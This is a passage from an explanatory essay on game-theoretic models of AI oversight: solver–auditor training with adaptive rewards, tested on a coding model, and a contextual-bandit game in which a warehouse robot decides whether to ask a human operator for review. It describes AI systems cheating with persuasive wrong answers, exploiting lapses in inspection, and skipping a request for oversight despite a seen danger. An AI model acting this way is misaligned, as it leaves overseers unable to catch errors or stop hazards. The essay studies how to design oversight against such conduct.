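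These results are mildly encouraging for a regulator that wants to use heavier fines against a developer, because people make the decisions on both sides. They are less relevant to two AI systems that adjust to each other over thousands of rounds of training. Such systems might learn to exploit a drop in inspection that people would overlook.

### Training a solver and an auditor together

Agarwal and colleagues studied such a pair, in which one language model, the *solver*, produces answers and a second, the *auditor*, decides whether to challenge them.

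In their theoretical model, the solver gets a training reward *r*<sub>A</sub> for a good answer or an unaudited one, and a lower reward *r*<sub>M</sub> for a bad answer that the auditor catches. It also gains Ω from giving a bad answer, because ordinary training can favour answers that are persuasive but wrong. The auditor earns *r*<sub>catch</sub> for catching a bad answer, pays *r*<sub>audit</sub> for every audit, and loses a further *r*<sub>fp</sub> if it challenges a good answer. In the mixed equilibrium,

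chance of a good answer = (*r*<sub>catch</sub> − *r*<sub>audit</sub>) / (*r*<sub>catch</sub> + *r*<sub>fp</sub>)

chance of an audit = Ω / (*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>M</sub>).

This is the inspection game again. Suppose the temptation is 4, the penalty is 5, the audit cost is 0.2, the reward for a catch is 1, and false alarms carry no loss. As before, the formulas give an audit rate of 80 per cent and bad answers 20 per cent of the time. If each false alarm instead carries a loss of 0.2 for the auditor, the share of bad answers rises to a third.

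A designer can in principle put the equilibrium anywhere by choosing the rewards. But training may not settle there, and the designer's preferred outcome, good answers with no audits, is not an equilibrium as long as the solver has any incentive to cheat. Agarwal and colleagues therefore keep changing the rewards during training. Because the models adjust gradually, a controller that reacts to their recent behaviour may be able to hold them near an outcome that no fixed set of rewards would sustain.

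The researchers tried this with a coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct-7B, as both solver and auditor. The solver either wrote a program or declined. The auditor either wrote a test it expected the program to fail or let the program pass. The researchers then ran the program on known tests to check whether it was correct, and scored the result according to what a human overseer might want.

| Result | Value to the overseer |
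|---|---|
| Correct program, no challenge | 1.0 |
| Wrong program, auditor catches it | 0.5 |
| Solver declines | 0.1 |
| Correct program, auditor challenges it | −0.3 |
| Wrong program, auditor misses it | −1.0 |

In each of 80 rounds, the controller picks one of eight sets of rewards, trains the solver and then the auditor with it, and measures the overseer's average value on problems kept out of training. It tends to pick sets that have scored well recently, but continues to try sets whose scores are still uncertain.

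The main result is a fall in what the researchers call hallucination, the share of all attempts in which the solver submits a wrong program. On held-out problems, this share fell from 0.619 to 0.286 when the controller changed the rewards. It ended at 0.608 and 0.598 with two sets of fixed rewards, and at 0.622 when the solver was trained alone. The researchers had built the controller's options from the set that ended at 0.598. The comparison suggests that changing the rewards mattered, at least in that run.

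The improvement carried over less well to LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems. Hallucination there was 0.5675 with the controller and 0.84 with one of the fixed sets of rewards. But the solver declined so often that it solved fewer problems than with fixed rewards, and the overseer's value was lower than for the original, untrained model. A solver can lower its hallucination rate to zero by declining every problem, so it is more reassuring that the programs this one did submit were correct more often than those of the other versions.

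Each version was trained only once. The reported margins of error reflect the choice of test problems but not variation between training runs, so a second run might give quite different results. The training algorithm also had access to whether each program worked, which real overseers seldom have, so it could penalise the solver for errors that the auditor had missed. Because the controller changed several rewards at once, the main comparison does not show whether a heavier penalty on the solver makes the auditor less vigilant. To find out, a developer could raise that penalty alone, repeat the training several times, and record how often the auditor challenges.

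### When asking for oversight is costly

In some models, such as *The Oversight Game* (2025), the AI system decides when a human should review its actions. According to Tong's *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), the AI system in this game proposes an action and either goes ahead or asks, and a human can trust the proposal or override it. These interactions lower payoffs, so it is not obvious how often they should happen. The game also assumes full information, which favors the overseer because an AI system often has information that the human lacks.

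Tong drops that assumption. In one example, a warehouse robot proposes to fetch an item quickly from a high shelf. To an operator who cares about safety, this is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is failing. The robot can see the bracket and the operator can't, but she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it is failing. The proposal is then worth 49 to her on average, so she would trust the robot if it asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and wouldn't change her decision, so the robot goes ahead without asking even when it has seen that the bracket is failing.

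In this example, the act of overseeing is free, and the operator steps in if she thinks the chance of danger is above 34 per cent. If stepping in cost her 100, that threshold would rise to about 42 per cent, and she would ignore more requests.

The problem disappears if the operator believes that the robot asks only when it has found a danger. She then takes a request as a sign that the bracket is failing, and stops the robot. The robot doesn't know how much she cares about safety, and thinks there is an even chance that she would want to stop it. Asking is still better than never asking, by an average of 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100), or 96. Over repeated rounds, the operator can learn to take requests seriously, either because earlier requests have raised her suspicion or because she has seen accidents. To avoid relying on accidents, the developer should tell operators in advance what a request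 means and check that the system does not ask without cause.

Tong's robot and operator share the same payoff, so the robot never gains from staying silent about a danger the operator would want to stop. A system that stood to gain from the breach would not ask, and the developer would again have to pay for inspections that it hopes will find nothing.
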